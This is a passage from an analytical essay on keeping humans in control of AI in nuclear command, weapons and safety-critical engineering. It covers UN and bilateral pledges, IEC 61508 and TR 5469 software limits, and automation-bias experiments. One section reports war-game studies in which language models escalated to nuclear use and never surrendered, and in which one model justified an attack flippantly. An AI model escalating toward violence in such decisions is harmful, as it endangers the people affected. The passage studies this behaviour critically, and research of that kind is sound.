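| Trump and Xi, November 2026, as Bessent described it | Humans "involved" | Unclear | Involvement only | Unclear |

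France's *Explanation of vote* (2025), delivered at the United Nations on behalf of France, the United Kingdom and the United States, commits the three governments to "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" their decisions on nuclear use. France and the United Kingdom describe this formula as long-standing policy. It covers the steps before and after the decision and assumes that a head of state or government will make the decision itself. The word "informing" broadens the pledge to include warning and planning. But the three governments do not define "critical", and an analyst who checks an AI system's reading of a radar track is arguably both in control and involved. The formula is therefore closer to a duty to oversee AI at many steps than to an exclusion of AI from any of them.

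About sixty governments endorsed the same formula in the Blueprint for Action, which came out of a summit on military AI in Seoul in September 2024. Most of them have no nuclear weapons, so for them the formula concerned how other states should behave. China attended the summit but did not endorse the document.

Two months later, on 16 November 2024, China accepted a narrower commitment when Xi Jinping and Joe Biden affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The commitment covers only the final decision, so an AI system could assess warnings of an attack and rank the president's options without breaching it.

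In the defence authorisation act for 2025, Congress also made it US policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that "positive human actions" carry out the president's decisions. A system that launched unless an officer stopped it would violate this principle even though it involved a human, because the launch would require no human action. The provision is a statement of policy and sets no penalty. A bill introduced in 2023, the Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act, would have gone further by denying federal money for any launch by an autonomous system without meaningful human control, but it did not become law.

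The most extensive commitment is in the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), usually cited as resolution 80/23. It demands human control and oversight over all NC3 systems, with or without AI. It also urges nuclear-weapon states to publish policies affirming that NC3 systems with AI "will not autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use. The second request comes closest to excluding AI, but the word "autonomously" would still allow a system that proposes a launch and waits for approval. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) uses "nuclear-weapon states" to mean only China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. If the resolution uses the term in the same way, it does not ask India, Israel, North Korea or Pakistan to publish such policies.

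Both requests apply until states have eliminated nuclear weapons, so better AI would not end them. They are not legally binding.

### What Trump and Xi agreed

The most recent understanding is also the vaguest. Donald Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026, and the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, described the result on television afterwards. The Reuters report carried as AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes three versions from him, using "SI", for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred term for AI:

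- humans should always be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes";
- SI should not be "autonomous for major military actions";
- neither country should launch a "major military operation" without a human being involved.

These rules differ. The first covers every military decision, but its wording allows the machine to make the decision as long as a human is somehow involved. The other two cover only major actions, and Bessent did not say what counts as major. A nuclear strike surely does, but a swarm of drones sent against a single radar station might not. He did not mention nuclear weapons in the remarks Reuters quoted.

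"Involved" is also weaker than the "control" that Biden and Xi had affirmed two years earlier, since a clerk who forwards an order is involved in it without controlling it. The report carried by AsiaOne relays only Bessent's remarks, and these don't make clear which version the two presidents had in mind. By contrast, the 2024 affirmation has an agreed sentence, which the General Assembly could quote in its resolution a year later.

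### The vote on resolution 80/23

No state with nuclear weapons voted for the resolution. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) reports that the Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, approved Mexico's draft by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions. The full Assembly adopted it on 1 December 2025 by 118 to 9, again with 44 abstentions. According to the United Nations, six of the nine opponents were nuclear-armed (the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France, North Korea and Israel), and the others were Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. The three remaining nuclear-armed states, Pakistan, India and China, abstained.

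The United States, Britain and France objected in a single sentence that the text "does not sufficiently reflect the potential benefits" of AI. In the next sentence they repeated their own pledge, so they evidently did not object to human control itself. Mennesson and Harjani suggest that the nuclear-armed states wanted to guard against the expectations that even a non-binding resolution can create. That seems to me a plausible reading of the votes, but it is hard to prove from the speeches.

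Klare reports that the United States gave a broader reason for opposing a companion resolution on military AI in general, which it feared was a step towards "a global governance regime". It did not make that argument about the nuclear resolution.

Russia objected at greater length. According to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025), its delegate argued that such talks belong mainly among states with nuclear weapons and within wider discussions of strategic stability. He also called the initiative premature because governments share no definition of AI or of human control and could interpret any commitment differently.

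The complaint about definitions has some merit. Switzerland, which voted for the resolution, made a similar one in the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025), saying that the text did not address what is specific to human control of nuclear weapons. But governments can rule out clear cases before they agree on the marginal ones. A launch without any human order is outside human control however AI is defined, and China and the United States had already affirmed as much in 2024.

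Other delegations disagreed about whether Mexico had asked for too much. Japan abstained, citing the need to balance risks against opportunities. Egypt voted in favour but regretted how far the sponsors had weakened the text to try to win over nuclear-armed states, which still rejected it.

The resolution put the subject on the agenda of the Assembly's next session, in autumn 2026. Luna (2026), in *México busca impedir que IA decida uso de armas de destrucción masiva*, reported on 3 November that Mexico was promoting an international initiative to keep AI from deciding on the use of weapons of mass destruction, which also include chemical and biological weapons. A month later, at a conference the nuclear powers did not attend, the 75 parties to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons called for nuclear weapons to stay under human control, according to Periódico Zócalo's *Piden 75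 países mantener bajo control humano las armas nucleares* (2026).

India abstained on resolution 80/23, but it told the Conference on Disarmament, a negotiating forum in Geneva, in 2026 that human judgment must remain at the core of nuclear decisions (Ballawar, 2026, *Human Control and India's Nuclear Doctrine in Age of AI*). *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) reports that governments and nongovernmental organisations met in Geneva in June 2026 for the first UN-sponsored exchange on military AI. Agreement on the principle of human control is widespread, but there are disputes about who may write it down and how much of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) it should cover.

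### AI in warning and planning

US Strategic Command, which is responsible for American nuclear forces, wants to use AI in the steps before a launch decision. General Anthony Cotton, then its commander, said in October 2024 that AI would improve decision-making, but that the command must never let it make the decisions. He told Congress in 2025 that the command would use AI to support and speed up human decisions, while authority and accountability stayed with people. Cotton described purposes, such as analysing data faster and getting information to commanders sooner, but did not identify particular systems, so outsiders cannot tell how much machine learning is already used in American warning or planning.

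One model could combine satellite and radar data and report an attack with 97% confidence, while another sorts through hundreds of prepared plans and selects three for the president. He could refuse all three, so the 2024 pledge would be kept, but software would have supplied both his reason for acting and his options. In Moor's terms, the president would make the decision in the narrow sense, but much of the decision in the broad sense would already have been made.

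The risks that worry governments arise mostly in these earlier steps, so a pledge that humans will make the final decision does not prevent them. In the preamble to resolution 80/23, the UN General Assembly cites malfunction, intrusion, bias and hallucination, meaning false output that looks credible. Mennesson and Harjani add that developers have little data to train or test such a system on, so one that does well in simulations may fail in a real crisis. An enemy could also tamper with the training data to make the system ignore a particular threat, and the tampering might go unnoticed until the attack.

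Excluding AI from warning as well would have a drawback, because a good system might recognise a false alarm that tired analysts had mistaken for a real attack. Australia and Switzerland both voted for the resolution but argued that it should have given more attention to how AI might reduce nuclear risk. A government could reasonably want AI to help test a warning and still bar it from ordering a launch. It would then need a separate rule for warning, such as requiring analysts to confirm an attack from data the model has not processed.

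Most of these concerns are capability-dependent grounds, since better testing and security would reduce them. Australia's delegate raised a different kind of reason in the debate when she quoted her foreign minister's view that "human judgment and human conscience" should constrain any decision to use nuclear weapons. Improving a system's accuracy would not address the appeal to conscience. That appeal supports reserving the decision for people, but gives much less reason to keep software from tracking missiles.

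### Whether anyone could verify a pledge

None of these commitments provides for inspections. The General Assembly asks states only to report voluntarily on their policies and how they implement them, "without prejudice to national security".

Inspectors can use satellite images to count missile silos, but not to tell whether a person or a program assessed a warning. To check that, they would need access to some of the most secret software a state owns, and what they learned might help an enemy disable it. The operators could also install a different version the day after an inspection. Mennesson and Harjani note that nuclear-armed states have been consistently reluctant to disclose any details of NC3.

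Outsiders can check whether a government has published a policy. They could perhaps also check part of a rule requiring positive human action, because a state could demonstrate the keys, codes and crews needed to carry out a launch order, though this would not prove that there was no other way to launch.

Leaders have a reason to keep the promise even without inspectors, because a machine that could start a nuclear war would take away their authority. This motive is weaker if they fear that a surprise attack would kill them before they could respond. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter in the 1980s for that case. It was meant to pass on launch orders after the leadership had been destroyed, though by most accounts officers in a bunker still had to take the last step. The wording of a pledge also matters. Mennesson and Harjani define AI in NC3 as systems trained on large datasets,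 rather than systems that follow pre-programmed rules. A pledge limited to AI in that sense would not cover an automatic launcher built with 1980s technology, but a pledge of "human control over the decision" would.

ORF's *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), an analysis from an Indian think tank, describes resolution 80/23 as a cautious step towards reducing risk, limited by rivalry and uneven commitments. That seems fair. Officials can still cite an unverifiable promise when a colleague proposes more automation, but it does little to reassure a rival.

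### Language models in simulated crises

Some researchers have let language models decide whether to launch nuclear weapons in games. The results offer some evidence about how such models handle escalation, but they do not test the pledges directly, since no government proposes to let a chatbot order a strike.

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), by Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues, describes an early experiment in which a single model played all eight fictional countries in each game. Over fourteen turns, it chose from a list of actions that ran from negotiation to nuclear attack. The researchers tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2, Llama 2 and a version of GPT-4 without the usual training to behave as an assistant. Each model played ten games from each of three starting situations (a neutral one, an invasion and a cyberattack). All five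 models tended to escalate in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. The version of GPT-4 without assistant training was the most erratic, and once justified an attack with the words "We have it! Let's use it."

Those models are long out of date. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers, two models at a time. On each turn, they assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, and chose a public signal and an action, which did not have to match. The actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself. The 21 games lasted 329 turns in total.

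At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind intended for the battlefield, in 95% of the games. Full-scale nuclear attacks on the other country were rare. No model surrendered or fully gave way, however badly it was losing, although some temporarily reduced the violence. GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in open-ended games but escalated sharply when it faced a deadline.

The 95% figure is not an estimate of how often AI would start a nuclear war. It comes from only 21 games, and it counts every game in which either side crossed the nuclear threshold at least once over many turns. The crisis game also offered nuclear weapons as an option, and the models may have treated it as fiction. Without results from people playing the same game under the same rules, there is no way to tell how much of the escalation came from the models and how much from the game's design. Developers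 have since replaced all three models, and GPT-5.2's response to deadlines suggests that small changes in the set-up can matter as much as the choice of model.

The experiments are more relevant to advice than to launch authority. A staff officer might ask a similar model to suggest responses to an attack or to play the enemy in an exercise. If the model treats a tactical nuclear strike as an ordinary next move, that option could reach a president who keeps full control over the final decision. The results give a reason to test models before using them in planning. They add little to the case for a permanent exclusion, because a developer could train a future model to be more cautious in these games, and that would not weaken the argument from conscience.

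### The talks on autonomous weapons

Autonomous weapons, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action. International rules on them have even wider support than resolution 80/23, with 163 states backing a General Assembly resolution on the subject, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. Yet no treaty specifically prohibits these weapons. Governments have discussed them since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, where decisions require consensus, so a single state can block an agreement. *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"* (Rojas, 2026) reported that governments were still preparing to debate, in mid-November 2026, whether to forbid machines from deciding what to attack.

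Many governments favour banning autonomous weapons that nobody can use in compliance with the laws of war and setting conditions for the rest, such as limits on where and for how long they may operate. Only the ban would be an exclusion. US policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This is a standard rather than a rule, and it permits autonomous weapons if commanders and designers meet it.

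A complete ban on machines selecting targets is harder to agree on than a pledge that humans will make nuclear launch decisions, because armed forces already own weapons that the ban would prohibit. Some ships, for example, carry guns that can detect and shoot down incoming missiles without a sailor approving each shot. A navy that accepted the ban would have to switch off a defence it relies on, whereas a president who promises to make the nuclear decision personally gives up nothing he planned to use.

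## Safety integrity levels and the limits they place on software

Engineers who design protection systems for chemical plants, railways and nuclear reactors also restrict what software may do, mostly for numerical reasons. They work out the maximum failure rate a system may have, then ask whether anyone can show that a program stays within it. Machine learning does badly on this test. But the standards seldom forbid it outright, and the work they keep from AI usually goes to a simpler machine rather than a person.

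### A safety function and its required reliability

A pressure vessel in a chemical plant has a control system that normally keeps the pressure within limits. If that system fails, a separate protection system acts. Its sensors measure the pressure, a controller compares the readings with a fixed limit, and a valve cuts off the inflow when the readings exceed that limit. Together these parts perform a safety function, which is a task that brings equipment to a safe state, or keeps it in one, when a particular hazard arises.

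The main international standard for such systems is IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). It has seven parts and dates from 1998, with a second edition in 2010. Designers who follow it estimate how much risk each safety function must remove, then assign the function a safety integrity level (SIL), from SIL 1 (least strict) to SIL 4 (strictest). The table shows the limits for each level, as given in *Functional Safety*, a Norwegian textbook chapter (Lundteigen, 2026).

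| Level | Functions needed less than once a year: probability of failing when needed | Functions needed more often or continuously: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 100 million |

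If the pressure climbs too high once a year on average and the protection system fails on one such occasion in 200, the system is in SIL 2 and the plant can expect an uncontrolled rise in pressure about once in 200 years. This allowance for failure covers the sensors, controller and valve together, so only part of it is available for the controller's program. Some industries consider SIL 4 unrealistic and don't use it, according to Lundteigen, but many railway signalling functions reach it.

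Software fails because someone made a mistake in the specification or the code, and it will fail again whenever the same conditions return. Engineers can still speak of its probability of failure, because they don't know when those conditions will occur, but they can't calculate that probability from the age of the parts, as they might for a valve that wears out. For software, a SIL is therefore mainly a list of methods. The stricter the level, the more the IEC expects of the people who specify, write and check the program.

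### The entry on artificial intelligence

The software tables in Part 3 of IEC 61508 grade each technique at each safety integrity level (SIL) as highly recommended, recommended, not recommended, or having no recommendation for or against it. The table on software architecture includes "Artificial intelligence - fault correction". The IEC (1997) made no recommendation about this technique at SIL 1 and graded it "not recommended" at SIL 2, 3 and 4. The 2010 edition kept those grades.

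Engineers may still use a technique that is "not recommended", but they should explain why during safety planning and get the agreement of the assessor, who judges whether the project meets the standard. The same applies if they leave out a highly recommended technique. The "not recommended" grade therefore works like a licensing requirement with a presumption against approval, whereas an exclusion would not let the assessor approve the technique at all.

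The row also covers fewer uses of AI than its first two words suggest. Part 7, which explains the techniques, is available as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2009). It describes AI that forecasts faults, corrects them, and supports maintenance and supervision, using rules that engineers might derive from the system's specification. The references date from 1986 and 1989, when AI of this kind usually meant expert systems built from explicit rules. A note refers to a warning elsewhere in part 7 that safety systems should normally discard faulty data instead of trying to repair it. The table's next row, on software that rearranges itself around failed components, has the same grades as the AI row. The drafters seem to have worried about systems that change how they work while the plant is running, whether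 or not they involve AI.

They were not hostile to AI in general. From SIL 2 upwards, the same table recommends the "safety bag", an independent computer that monitors the main one and stops it from entering an unsafe state. Part 7's only reference for this technique is a conference paper, *Using AI Techniques to Improve Software Safety*.

A neural network that decides when to shut the valve is not correcting faults in this sense, so the row does not literally apply to it. Lundteigen nevertheless writes that the 2010 edition "does not permit" AI. As a reading of the row, that is too strong. But she bases it on properties that the standard expects of all safety software, and gives a reason why AI has trouble with each:

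- Engineers should be able to check the specification, but for a trained system the training data largely take its place.
- They should be able to find design faults, but they can't review a trained network line by line.
- The program should be simple enough to understand and verify fully.
- It should behave predictably every time, but a network may do something unexpected if its training data were incomplete.

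*The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), guidance from the IET, a British engineering institution, likewise finds that AI developers use very different methods from those in conventional safety standards. It concludes that developers will have to use other safety arguments to make up for this difference.

In practice, the general software requirements do more to keep neural networks out of safety functions than the row that mentions AI. If developers can't produce the evidence these requirements call for, the network is excluded even without a specific prohibition. All four of Lundteigen's reasons are capability-dependent grounds, since each would weaken if engineers could specify and check trained systems better.

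### How much testing can prove

Testing the valve's controller as a black box might avoid these difficulties. A short calculation gives the amount of testing required.

1. Let p be the probability that the controller fails on a demand, an occasion when it ought to shut the valve. It passes n independent demands in a row with probability (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>.
2. The engineers want 99% confidence that p is below some limit. They need enough demands that a controller exactly at the limit would pass them all no more than 1% of the time, so (1 − p)<sup>n</sup> ≤ 0.01.
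3. Taking logarithms gives n ≥ ln(0.01) / ln(1 − p). When p is small, this is about 4.6/p.

The same reasoning works for functions that run continuously, with hours in place of demands.

| Claim, with 99% confidence | Testing needed without a failure | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 in 1,000 per demand | 4,600 demands | 3 days at one test a minute |
| Below 1 in 10,000 per demand | 46,000 demands | 32 days at one test a minute |
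| Below 1 in 100 million per hour | 460 million hours | About 52,500 years |
| Below 1 in 1 billion per hour | 4.6 billion hours | About 525,000 years |

The official figures agree. The Regulator Task Force on Safety Critical Software's *Licensing of safety critical software for nuclear reactors* (2026) gives about 50,000 failure-free tests to show, with 99% confidence, that the probability of failure is no more than one in 10,000. The Bureau of Indian Standards text of IEC 61508, Part 7, gives 300 failure-free runs for one in 100 at 95% confidence, and 690,000 for one in 100,000 at 99.9%.

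For the valve, a month of automated testing could support a claim at the edge of SIL 4. The impractical test times apply to functions that must work continuously, such as an airliner's flight controls. Testing a thousand copies at once would reduce 525,000 years to 525, which is still too long. A simulator that runs faster than real time would help more, but only if it reproduces the rare conditions in which the program would fail.

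Two papers from 1993 made this argument well known. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, showed that the usual statistical methods would all require far too much testing at such levels. Littlewood and Strigini, in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, argued that an observer who knows only that a program has run for a thousand hours without failing should give it about an even chance of surviving another thousand. Other evidence can improve those odds, but for a thousand hours of testing to support a claim of one failure in a billion hours, the observer would have to be almost convinced of it before the test began.

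The calculation also rests on assumptions, which the Regulator Task Force on Safety Critical Software lists. The tests must reflect real operating conditions, so passing 46,000 simulated emergencies is no evidence that a network can handle a kind of emergency the simulator leaves out. The tests must also be independent, so 46,000 readings from ten simulated accidents count as ten trials, or not many more. Finally, the testers must notice every failure, which requires a reliable way to know the right answer. This is trivial when the question is whether the pressure exceeds a limit, but harder when it is whether a camera image contains a pedestrian, because a person may have to label each image and will sometimes get it wrong.

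The count must also contain no failures. If the controller fails once and the engineers don't change it, they need about 66,000 demands in all to support the same claim. If they repair it, they have a new program and strictly ought to start again from zero. The same applies to a retrained neural network. A company that retrained its network every month and tested it at the rate in the table would finish testing each version at about the time it had to replace it.

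The calculation applies to any system treated as a black box, including a conventional program or a human operator. Engineers can, however, inspect how conventional software works. The nuclear regulators want evidence about the product, the development process and the competence of the staff, and they do not accept testing of the finished code as sufficient. Evidence about the product is hardest to get for a neural network, unless interpretability research makes its workings clearer, so the safety argument has to rely more on testing, even though testing is weakest there.

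### Limits on what anyone may claim

Nuclear regulators have turned this reasoning into a rule of thumb about claims. The Regulator Task Force on Safety Critical Software consists of eleven regulators and technical support organisations from nine countries, including Britain, China, Germany and South Korea. Its members agree unanimously that a claim of less than one failure in 10,000 for a single software-based system, whether per demand or per year, "shall be treated with extreme caution". This falls slightly short of a cap. But the task force adds that current techniques cannot demonstrate ultra-high reliability, so someone has to decide on a limit. (Its document is an agreed technical position, and national regulations may differ.)

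The limit applies to the reliability that engineers can claim for a program, whatever its true reliability. Even a program that would run for a million years without failing gets only as much credit as the evidence supports. Better ways of demonstrating performance would relax the limit, but better performance alone would not. This ground for exclusion is capability-dependent in an unusual way, because it depends more on what engineers can prove about a machine than on how good the machine is.

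If a plant needs more reliability than designers can claim for one program, they have to find it elsewhere, for instance in a second system built differently. The task force requires such diversity "as needed" to protect against failures with a common cause, and designers must document and justify any decision not to use it. They are also not allowed to compensate for poor quality by adding more systems, for example by using four that each fail one time in ten instead of one that fails one time in 10,000.

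Adding a second system may improve safety less than expected, because both systems may fail on the same demands. If each fails on one demand in 10,000 and the failures are independent, both will fail together on one demand in 100 million. If they fail on exactly the same demands, both will fail together on one in 10,000, and the second system adds nothing. Separate teams can make the same mistake, especially if they work from the same faulty specification. Butler and Finelli pointed out that, at these levels, confirming that two programs fail independently would take an impossible amount of testing.

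This is a reason to make the second system as different as possible from the first. When a plant needs diverse safety systems and one uses a computer, most members of the task force recommend considering a simple non-computer system for the other. One example is a pressure switch wired directly to the valve. The switch can't account for chemistry or trends, but an engineer can understand it completely.

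Such a rule differs from rules that reserve a function for people, such as those on judges or therapists. Plant designers regard the operator as another component that may fail, and their reason for keeping software out of the backup is not to have an operator watch the gauge and shut the valve by hand. An AI controller must therefore be compared with a switch, and showing that AI is more reliable than people would not be enough to justify using it.

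The task force says that its positions also apply to AI and machine learning. It sets no separate ban on them, but some of its rules for ordinary code would be difficult for a neural network to satisfy. For example, code must be traceable to the software requirements and verifiable against them, and it must not change its own instructions while running. Developers can meet the last rule by freezing a network before installing it, but tracing one of its millions of weights to a requirement is much harder.

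Civil aviation has a stricter target, but regulators do not ask developers to prove that software meets it, which would be impossible by testing. They want a failure that would destroy an airliner to be "extremely improbable", usually interpreted as less than one in a billion per flight hour, and no single failure may be enough to destroy the aircraft. DO-178C, the usual standard for airborne software, sorts programs into five levels by the harm a failure could do and prescribes more demanding reviews and tests where that harm is greater. Regulators accept this work as adequate, though it does not show that the program fails less than once in a billion hours.

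Under DO-178C, developers are also expected to trace code to requirements, which creates much the same obstacle for neural networks as the nuclear rules do. Neural networks have flown, but under special conditions. In the early 2000s, NASA tested a modified F-15 whose neural network helped the pilot control the aircraft after simulated damage. Ladkin (2024), in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, notes that a human pilot was on board and that the flights took place over thinly populated desert.

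### Technology classes and usage levels

In January 2024 the international standards bodies ISO and IEC published a technical report, TR 5469, that replaces the single row on AI with a grid. The grid classifies uses of AI by how well engineers can verify the technology and what part it plays in the safety function (ISO/IEC, 2024). The report is guidance, so nobody has to follow it to comply with a standard.

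The report sorts AI into three technology classes. Engineers can develop and review class I technology under existing safety standards. Class II technology needs requirements and methods beyond those standards, but engineers can identify them. For class III, engineers know of no adequate methods. The classes do not correspond to types of algorithm. A simple linear model with hand-set parameters may belong to class I, and so may a machine-learned model if someone can analyse and verify its parameters afterwards. Deep learning models are more likely to be in class II or III, although the ordinary software libraries they run on can be in class I.

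The other axis, the usage level, describes what the AI does. The examples here apply the levels to the pressure vessel.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system, and can make decisions automatically | A network decides when to shut the valve |
| A2 | Part of the safety system, but cannot make decisions automatically | A network reports that a pressure sensor may be faulty |
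| B1 | Used only in development, for a function that can make decisions automatically | A tool generates the logic that shuts the valve |
| B2 | Used only in development, with no automatic decision-making | A tool suggests test cases |
| C | Outside the safety function, but can affect it indirectly | A network runs the normal pressure control, and so affects how often the valve must act |
| D | Outside the safety function, with no effect on it | A network forecasts sales on an isolated computer |

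Class I technology can follow existing standards at every level. Class II technology needs additional requirements that vary by level, except at level D. Class III technology can be used only at level D, because no suitable methods were known for levels A1 through C when the report was published.

The grid improves on the old row because it covers AI in general, separates a network that shuts the valve from one that only reports a faulty sensor, and ties the restriction to a gap in knowledge that someone might fill. Read strictly, though, the restriction is very broad. It would apply to a class III chatbot that suggests test cases for the valve's software, even though an engineer could check every suggestion.

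The report also describes a way to use AI without relying on it completely. *AI and Functional safety* (Myklebust, Lundteigen and Flehmig, 2024) presents a version in which a supervisory component checks whether the network's output is within safe limits and can switch control to a backup that does not use AI. The network might shut the valve early when it detects a worrying trend, while the pressure switch still shuts it at the fixed limit. If the switch meets the required SIL by itself, nobody has to prove how reliable the network is, only that it can't interfere with the switch.

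This arrangement works well for a valve because a simple device can recognise high pressure. No simple device can recognise a pedestrian, so the backup in a self-driving car has to be either cruder or another complicated system. A crude backup can still be worth having. In March 2018 an experimental Uber car hit and killed a woman who was walking her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Ladkin recounts that the software detected her but kept changing its classification of her in the last five seconds before the collision. Volvo, the car's manufacturer, had fitted a separate automatic braking system, but Uber had disabled it.

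### Ladkin's criticism

Ladkin, a specialist in system safety, argues that TR 5469 is based on too narrow a picture of AI. In the text he quotes, an AI system combines a model, which holds knowledge about a domain, with an algorithm, which queries the model to produce an output such as a prediction. The drafters considered the algorithm fairly ordinary software that existing standards could often cover.

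This doesn't describe adaptive control, the technique NASA used in its F-15. There the controller itself contains the neural network and sends commands to the aircraft's control surfaces. It is the part most likely to cause a crash, and existing standards are least able to deal with it. Ladkin also complains that the report does not define "algorithm", for which the IEC already has several definitions. He suggests judging AI components by three properties instead:

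- precision: whether questions in the component's domain have definite answers;
- accuracy: whether its answers match the facts;
- traceability: whether it can produce a chain of reasoning that justifies them.

Ladkin appears to have worked from a draft. The published ISO/IEC text defines "AI model" and refers to a model and its parameters, not to a model and an algorithm. A neural network in a flight controller fits that description, so this part of his criticism is now much weaker. His conclusion that the report does not deal adequately with adaptive control still holds, but for a different reason. From A1 to C, the grid covers only systems that finish learning before they enter service. NASA's network continued to learn during flight, so it would fall outside the grid.

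Ladkin's three properties are clearer than the report's classes because an engineer can ask about each separately. But they do not set the accuracy a component needs for a given SIL, or provide a way to demonstrate it. Ladkin acknowledges that turning them into a measure of risk is "the big question" and leaves it open.

### The next edition

ISO and IEC are preparing TS 22440, a successor to TR 5469. Unlike TR 5469, it will contain requirements. Comments on a committee draft of its third part, which gives examples of application, closed on 11 April 2026, according to the ISO/IEC entry.

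The changes listed for the third edition of IEC 61508 include a clarification of how the standard applies to AI, using the technology classes from TR 5469. Voting on part 1 closed on 13 November 2026, according to a catalogue entry for the IEC (2026) text that still lists it as in development. The 2010 edition remains current until the IEC publishes the new one.

*BS EN IEC 61508-1 ED3*, a draft on which the British standards body BSI invited comments, would apply to class I software without extra requirements and to class II software with the extra requirements in TS 22440. It would not apply to class III software, although engineers could still assign a SIL to the hardware that runs it. The equivalent sentence in *BS EN IEC 61508-3 ED3*, the draft on software, mentions all three classes but is so garbled that it could be read either way.

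The "not recommended" grade allows a developer to persuade an assessor to accept a class III network under the standard. If the final text follows the draft of part 1, the developer would no longer have that option and would first have to find methods good enough to move the network into class II. Railway engineers are more cautious. A planned amendment to their European software standard, *Railway Applications*, would add guidance on AI only for areas that are not safety-critical.

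Conventional software had to overcome similar objections. Lundteigen recalls that when programmable controllers reached industry in the 1980s, many safety engineers preferred electromechanical relays, because they could see how relays worked and feared that faults in software might stay hidden for years. The industry responded by developing methods for specifying and checking programs, which became IEC 61508. This work took more than a decade and depended on engineers being able to read the code.

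## Whether a human final decision keeps AI out

Engineers who keep a complicated program out of a safety function usually give the work to a simpler machine, while laws and pledges on AI more often give it to a person. Many of these laws and pledges reserve only the final decision. The EU's recital on judges, the GDPR's rule on "solely" automated decisions, and the 2024 affirmation by Biden and Xi all let AI do much of the work before that decision. How much such a rule excludes depends on how much is still undecided when the person takes over.

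### Five steps of a decision

| Step | Parole | Airstrike |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Software summarises the prisoner's file | Software combines satellite images and radio signals |
| Framing the options | It offers release now or another hearing in two years | It lists possible targets and weapons |
| Recommending | It advises against release | It puts one target at the top |
| Deciding | A board member signs | A commander approves |
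| Executing | The prison keeps the prisoner | A crew fires the missile |

Suppose the board member has three minutes for each prisoner, a one-page summary and a single recommendation. A ban on AI making the final decision keeps it out of the fourth step only, which in practice leaves her little more than the formal approval. She may refuse the recommendation, but everything she knows about the prisoner comes from the software that made it. If the summary leaves out a training course he completed, she won't notice. She also may not think of releasing him with an electronic tag, because nobody offered her that option.

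*The Decision No One Authored* (Walton, 2026) makes a similar point about hiring. A recruiter who receives a ranked list of applicants can override it at any time, but the ranking depends on a definition of a "high performer" drawn from the firm's old records, which she has never examined. She therefore controls the outcome without having judged what counts as merit.

### Experiments on deference to machines

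Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine more than its reliability justifies. People may act on the machine's wrong advice, or overlook a problem because the machine didn't flag it.

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested how far advice sways people in a military task. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to tell their own side's aircraft from the enemy's by features such as wing shape. After five practice rounds with feedback, each person classified ten aircraft, with 7 or 10 seconds for each. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst described as either extensively trained or still in training. The researchers randomized whether the advice was right.

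Participants changed their answers 23% of the time. With an AI adviser, the estimated rate was 20% for people with the least background in AI, 25% for those with a moderate amount and 16% for those with the most. Some of the advice was right, so a changed answer isn't necessarily a mistake, and these figures measure influence more than bias.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 young, university-educated people from the earlier survey on the same task. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer themselves, the cadets followed wrong AI advice about 8% of the time and the others about 18%, after adjusting for age, practice scores and other differences. Training may explain the gap, though the researchers could not prove it.

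Doctors have done worse in some experiments. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study in which Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggested ratings, supposedly from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The study shows how strong the effect can be, but it doesn't show how often it happens, because few hospitals would knowingly use a product with so many errors.

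Teaching doctors about AI does not remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course that included evaluating AI output. They diagnosed six written cases with optional recommendations from GPT-4o. The group given sound recommendations scored 84.9% on average, compared with 73.3% for the group whose recommendations contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. Because the researchers planted the errors, the result reflects the doctors' behavior more than the abilities of GPT-4o, which is now an old model.

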